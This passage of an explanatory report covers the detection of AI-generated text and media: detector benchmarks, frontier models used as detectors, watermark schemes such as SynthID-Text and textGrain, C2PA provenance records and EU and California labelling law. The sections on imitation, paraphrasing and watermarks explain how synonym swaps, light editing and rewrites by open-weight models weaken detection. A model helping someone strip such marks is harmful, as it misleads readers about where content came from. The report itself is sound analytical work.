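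The same detectors do much better on older benchmarks. RAID, a public collection from 2024, was an early common standard for comparing detectors. On text by six of its chat models, Binoculars caught 77.1% and Fast-DetectGPT 47.9%, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On MIRAGE, a benchmark from 2025, they caught 24.2% and 3.3%. The two benchmarks use different texts as well as different models, so the drop can't all be due to better AI writing. SnapJudge, a detector that Huang and colleagues trained on neither benchmark, caught 84.2% on RAID and 99.5% on MIRAGE.

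### Detectors that keep up

Commercial detectors change as often as the models do. Pangram says version 3.1 of its detector got better at detecting text from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In spring 2026 the company acknowledged that its detector had been classifying some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Version 3.3 followed in May, and Pangram (2026) lists better detection of Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4 among its changes. These are the company's own claims, but they fit the pattern in independent tests, where a detector misses text from a new model at first and an update then fixes most of the problem.

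Huang and colleagues ran Pangram 3.3.2 and its update, Pangram 4, on the same passages, the LaTeX source of text by the five earlier frontier models. Pangram 3.3.2 labelled 13% of proofs and 58% of prose as wholly or partly AI-made, and Pangram 4 labelled 36% of proofs and 80% of prose that way.

Many of the remaining misses result from the detector's threshold, which a company can set cautiously to avoid accusing people wrongly. Pangram 4 uses a very cautious threshold, and the company reports that it wrongly flags about 0.004% of human texts. When Huang and colleagues moved the threshold to allow 0.1%, detection of proofs rose from 36% to 87.5%. The figure is approximate because they set the new threshold using only 3,000 human passages, but it shows that the detector's scores already separated most of the proofs from human writing.

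The best commercial detectors kept up with frontier models on ordinary prose from 2025 to mid-2026. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors in 2025 on six kinds of writing, including news, novels and restaurant reviews. Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates were close to zero on medium and long passages, and that its worst result on short ones was missing 2% of restaurant reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPTZero and Originality.ai also did well on longer texts. Open-source detectors were far worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief on the same work, reports that they labeled up to 78% of human text as AI-made.

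Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors on newer models in June 2026. It used 495 human passages from before ChatGPT and 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from short, plain prompts. Each passage was about 500 words. Pangram missed none of the AI passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged no human passages, although with a sample of 495 the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 4%, mostly fiction.

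### Frontier models as detectors

Progress in AI also improves detection directly. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, the same simple request to judge who had written a text, without web access or examples for comparison. On 860 documents, accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Across the 61 models with an ECI score, accuracy and general capability correlated at 0.94. That correlation partly reflects both rising over the same two years, but the gain in accuracy is large.

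The full test covered 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human-written English texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. Sadasivan and colleagues' inequality implies that the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human texts like these is about 0.97 or more. AI prose from 2024 to 2026 as a whole was therefore still very different from human prose when nobody had tried to disguise it.

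Some of the human texts may have been in the frontier models' training data, so the models might have recognised familiar documents without learning to recognise human writing. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories newer than the training data, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles from after the models' release, the models agreed with Pangram 93–98% of the time. Agreement is a weaker check than a known answer, since two detectors can make the same mistake. One author works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, though the study's main comparison favours general-purpose models over Pangram on cost. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram.

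Open-weight models were weaker detectors. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, judged the prose correctly 83% of the time. A school or publisher that can't send confidential work to an outside company therefore has to accept more errors.

### Imitation, editing and paraphrasing

The good results depend on how people use the models. In a second test, Epoch AI asked the same three models to imitate particular authors' styles, and the detectors missed many more passages.

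| Share of AI passages missed | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Imitating an author, all genres | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Blog posts | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Scientific writing has strict conventions, so an author has fewer choices that might reveal AI use. Fiction allows far more freedom, and the detectors usually caught even good imitations. These counts treat a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection lowers Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

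Two accurate detectors can disagree about the same AI-edited essay because they require different amounts of editing before they count it as AI text. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified 81% of these edited texts, compared with 96.5% of fully AI-written ones. Pangram requires more editing before it labels a text AI-assisted, so Desai and colleagues didn't score it on this category.

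Huang and colleagues' two-way detectors had the opposite problem. Even at the strict 0.005% threshold, they flagged roughly 17–42% of peer reviews that people had written and then polished with AI. Raising the threshold until nearly all of those reviews passed also let most of the fully AI-written reviews through. A later version trained on three categories (human, polished and generated) separated them much better.

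Deliberately disguising AI-generated text lowers detectors' accuracy further. Sadasivan and colleagues found that automatic paraphrasing substantially reduced detection by every type of detector they tested, usually with only a slight loss of text quality. GPTZero and Originality.ai were also vulnerable to disguising tools in Jabarian and Imas's tests. Detector companies now train on disguised text, so the loss of accuracy depends on how recently the detectors and the disguising tools were updated. This weakness does not depend on better models, because people could already disguise the output of much weaker ones.

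### Images, voices and video

The bound on AUROC applies equally to images, sound and video. There is less evidence for these media than for text on how detection changes over time, and most of it concerns older generators, but it shows the same difference between fixed and retrained detectors.

In 2020, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from a single image generator and found that it could recognise pictures from several others. The generators all used related methods and left similar patterns in the pixels. Three years later, Utkarsh Ojha and colleagues showed that such classifiers tended to label pictures from diffusion models as real, because these newer generators used a different method. A new generator can defeat a fixed detector by leaving different traces, even if its pictures are no closer to photographs.

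Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fake and genuine video, audio and images that had circulated online in 2024. The AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The older benchmarks were also cleaner than material from social media, so better fakes account for only part of the fall.

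Those percentages are two years old and predate today's generators, so they are a poor guide to current accuracy. Detectors also use faint traces that can disappear when a website compresses a file or a voice passes through a phone line. Video has an advantage in principle, since even a short clip contains hundreds of frames. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they add much less evidence than the same number of independent pictures.

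## How wide commercial use changes detection

Much of the AI-generated text in circulation comes from a few widely used models; ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users. This concentration makes detection easier, because a company that builds a detector can cheaply collect samples of those models' writing instead of having to find and sample thousands of unrelated models. When a new model is released, a few hundred new passages can restore much of the detector's accuracy.

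### Shared habits of wording

When millions of people use the same models, the words those models overuse spread through whole fields of writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, looked for such words in 14 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They adapted a method for counting excess deaths in a pandemic, extending each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and comparing it with actual use. In the first half of 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as the trend predicted, "underscores" in 11 times as many and "showcasing" in 10 times as many. The Covid pandemic had also changed the vocabulary of abstracts, but mostly by adding words for new subjects. Nearly all the excess words of 2024 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

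Each word's excess use sets a minimum on how many authors used AI. The published version of *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) puts that minimum at 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and at 40% in some groups of papers.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned the minimum into an estimate, using the full text of 1.19 million open-access papers. Suppose a share β of papers had help from a language model. Those papers contain a given word with probability p_AI, and the others contain it with probability p_human. The share of all papers containing the word is then

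q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_AI.

Solving for β gives (q − p_human) / (p_AI − p_human). Nobody can observe p_AI directly, but it can't exceed 1, so

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human).

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected from the pre-ChatGPT trend. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word shows that at least 25% had AI help. This lower bound gets closer to the true share when researchers look for any word from a large group, because nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of them. By this method, 19% of papers had AI help in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 89% in December 2025. On simulated data, the method recovered the true share to within two percentage points.

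This works only on a large collection. An editor who finds "these" in a single abstract learns almost nothing, because a third of human-written abstracts would contain the word anyway.

Wide use also makes marker words less reliable evidence of AI use, because people pick up words they read often. Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence of this in speech. If authors who don't use AI have adopted its vocabulary, the old trend understates p_human and the method overstates AI use. For example, if 90% of papers contain a marker word and the trend predicts 50%, the formula gives 80%. If the true human figure had risen to 70%, using that figure would give 67%. Other authors avoid the best-known marker words, which lowers the estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues believe both effects are smaller than that of direct AI editing. Their results also fit a 2026 report by the publisher Wiley, in which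 more than 70% of researchers surveyed in mid-2025 said they used AI to help them write.

The estimates for 2025 range from 28% in the UK to 85% in South Korea. Authors who write in a second language have more reason to use AI, but Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may just be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words. If so, part of the gap comes from differences in editing. Before 2023, papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority used the marker words much less than papers from English-speaking countries, but by 2025 the two groups used them about equally often.

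People write much of this text together with AI. In random 255-word passages from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections. Since 89% of whole papers had such signs, many papers probably mix AI-assisted passages with passages written without AI. Detectors are much less reliable on such mixed text.

### What a flag means when AI content is common

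The reliability of a flag depends on how much of the material is AI-made as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made items and has a false positive rate of 1%. If a share s of the items is AI-made, the chance that a flag is right is

0.9 × s / (0.9 × s + 0.01 × (1 − s)).

The table applies this to 10,000 items. Two of the shares are estimates by Holzwarth and colleagues, one for British papers in 2025 and one for all papers in December 2025.

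| AI-made share | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right | AI-made share of unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% | 0.5% |
| 28% | 2,520 | 72 | 97% | 4% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 9% |
| 89% | 8,010 | 11 | 99.9% | 45% |

As AI content becomes more common, a detector's flag becomes more reliable and the absence of a flag becomes less so. An editor can be nearly certain that an unflagged paper is human work when 5% of papers contain AI content, but at 89% the odds are little better than even. The last row also overstates the detector's performance, because the 89% includes papers with light AI editing, which detectors miss more often than fully AI-written text.

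As the AI share grows, each honest writer still has a 1% chance of being falsely accused. False flags fall in the table only because the total is fixed at 10,000. If people write as much as before and AI content is added on top, the number of false flags stays the same. OpenAI warned in 2024 that even an accurate detector would produce many false positives when run on large volumes of text, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026).

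A lower false positive rate solves most of this problem. At 0.01%, a flag is right 99.8% of the time even when only 5% of items are AI-made. But if nine papers in ten had some AI help, an editor learns little from even a correct flag and needs to know what the AI did.

### How a text watermark works

Large providers can make detection easier by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, to everything their models write. Google DeepMind published the best-known method for text, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of it.

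A language model normally chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it has given to the candidates. SynthID-Text keeps those probabilities but replaces the source of the randomness:

1. The software combines a secret key with the few tokens that came just before.
2. The result gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The software draws two candidates from the model's usual probabilities. The one with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
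4. Winners meet in further rounds, each with its own scores, and the last one left becomes the next token.

For example, suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and the next word is equally likely to be "overcast" or "grey". If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, then with a single round "overcast" loses only if both draws are "grey", so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. After a different sentence the key might give "grey" the 1 instead, so neither word becomes more common overall.

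Someone with the key can detect the watermark by recalculating the score of every token in a text and averaging the scores. Text written by a person who doesn't know the key will average about 0.5. Text with a single-round watermark will average 0.625 if the model chose between two equally likely words at each step. Over 100 such choices, the average typically varies by about 0.05 through chance, so the gap is 2.5 times the normal variation. Over 400 choices, the gap is five times the normal variation.

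The watermark only works where the model could choose between different words. In the title of Newton's *Principia*, the only possible next word is "Mathematica", so both candidates are the same and choosing between them adds no signal. The watermark is therefore weaker in factual passages, mathematics and code than in essays.

Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on live traffic by serving watermarked answers to some Gemini users. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side in a controlled study also saw no difference in quality. These tests are good evidence that a watermark needn't drive users away by making answers worse, but they don't measure how well it survives what users do to the text afterwards.

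### Short and edited text

OpenAI has published figures on that for textGrain, the watermark it announced in OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). textGrain lets a developer decide how much of the randomness in word choice the key may take over. Taking more gives a stronger signal but makes a model's answers less varied. An older method, for instance, tends to give identical answers to identical prompts. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this flexibility comes at the cost of a weaker signal. The detector gives each token a number Y between 0 and 1 and adds up

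T = −Σ ln(1 − Y).

In unmarked text, Y is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, and T averages 1 per token. The watermark favours tokens with a high Y, so marked text has a larger total.

At a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, but it did much worse on mathematics. In a separate test of 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

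In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*, Desmarais quotes Xiang Li, who helped write the textGrain report, explaining that changing one word can spoil a watermark's signal at several positions because each token choice depends on the tokens before it. If each choice depends on the previous four tokens, a changed token affects its own position and the next four. Random changes to 10% of the tokens would then leave 0.9⁵, or 59%, of positions intact, and changes to 25% would leave 24%. Light editing therefore does far more damage than the number of changed words suggests.

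A watermark also can't show who did the thinking. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word, even if a person wrote the original. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may choose too few words for the mark to be detectable. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers' own drafts could carry an AI signature if they have Claude clean up, translate or format them. This is very likely for translations but less likely for formatting.

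Each provider's key detects only that provider's mark, so a checker would have to query every provider. Because any one provider produces only a small share of the text, false positives also make up a larger share of flags. If a school checks 200-token passages and 5% of them carry OpenAI's mark, about one flag in five will be wrong. This may help explain why OpenAI initially limited its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations.

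### Signed provenance records

Images, sound and video can carry a record of their origin. The main standard, C2PA, comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When an AI tool that follows it makes a picture, the tool adds a note to the file's metadata that identifies the tool, along with a cryptographic signature. Anyone can check the signature against the provider's public certificate, and changing the picture breaks the match. Unlike a detector's score, a valid signature is nearly conclusive evidence of who signed the file. Some cameras add these records too, so the standard can also help show that a photograph is genuine.

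The signed record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists several causes, including uploads and downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots. This is a serious weakness for pictures on social media, which often go through several of these steps. OpenAI therefore also adds Google's SynthID watermark to the pixels of its images. The watermark contains less information than the signed record but is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both and gives no definite result when it finds neither.

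InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta combines C2PA records with image watermarks, and that open-source developers began working on countermeasures within hours of a text watermark's release.

### Why providers were slow to mark text

By August 2024, OpenAI had had a watermark and a detector for ChatGPT's text ready for about a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. Its staff were divided over releasing them, partly because a release could hurt revenue. In a company survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text.

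The survey recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do. OpenAI's worry still made sense, because if only one provider marks its text, anyone who wants to hide their AI use has a reason to switch to a rival. People who publish AI content openly may also dislike marks. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Politico article in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement with media drops significantly once people know AI made it. A provider with more users therefore has more to lose by marking its output.

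OpenAI moved faster where marks were less likely to expose its customers. It began adding C2PA records to images in 2024, SynthID to images in May 2026 and SynthID to audio that July. It did not announce text watermarks until 5 October 2026, two months after a European law began to require them. They are on by default only for ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union, though API customers elsewhere can switch them on. OpenAI says the limited release lets it learn from real use.

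Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to restrict it to one region. The worldwide rollout could have shown whether watermarking drives users away, but although Anthropic's sales growth slowed that quarter, there were several other possible reasons for the slowdown. The timing of text watermark releases suggests that regulation did more than competition to bring them about.

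### Models without a mark

Nobody can force people who run an open-weight model themselves to watermark its output. SynthID-Text and textGrain work in the software that chooses the next token, not in the model's parameters. Google has published free code for adding a text watermark, but using it is optional. Since open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, people can get unmarked text without using a much weaker model. They can also have an open-weight model rewrite text from Claude or ChatGPT, and Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its mark.

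Watermarks mostly identify AI text from people who aren't trying to hide its origin. They are still useful, because careless or indifferent users probably produce a large share of AI content. But the absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, and it becomes weaker as more good open-weight models become available.

### The law in Europe and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Organisations must visibly label any deepfakes they publish, and any AI text on matters of public interest that they publish without real human review. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, notes that checking only spelling and grammar doesn't count as review, and that the rules don't cover purely personal, non-professional use.

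| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most Article 50 duties, including marking by newly launched systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems that were already on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Duties to make watermark detection work across providers |

The law firm Paul, Weiss gives the last date, and Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) confirms the first two. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

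The EU has no clear legal benchmark for how well a mark must work. A European Commission (2026) study assessed techniques for text on effectiveness, robustness to editing, reliability, accessibility and interoperability, and called the existing ones promising. A voluntary code of practice offers companies a standard way to show compliance but exempts free-form text shorter than 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead its drafting, says that a watermark harms quality only in very short texts and that the threshold came from discussions with major providers. Social media posts and most reviews fall below the threshold, and detectors that work from the content alone do worst on short texts.

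About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic and Google. Signing shows intent, but what companies have released is better evidence of compliance. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August has supported marking from its first day. In August the company was still working on marks for its older models, which had a December deadline. OpenAI promised in October to reach EU users within weeks. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos through creators' disclosures, detection systems, C2PA records and watermarks, but that count includes labels from before the law and doesn't show how many AI-generated videos TikTok missed.

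OpenAI's rollout also raises a legal question, because it marks text according to where the user is, while the Act applies to companies outside the EU whenever people use their systems' output there. If someone in the US writes a report with ChatGPT and publishes it in France, the report might have no mark.

California's AI Transparency Act applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and offer a free tool for checking them. An amendment signed in October 2025 delayed the start from January to 2 August 2026. It also bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance records from uploaded files, among other duties that begin on 1 January 2027. Makers of cameras and other recording devices have duties from 2028. The platform rule addresses one of the main ways C2PA records get lost. The Act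 doesn't cover text, so California still lets providers choose whether to watermark their chatbots' writing.
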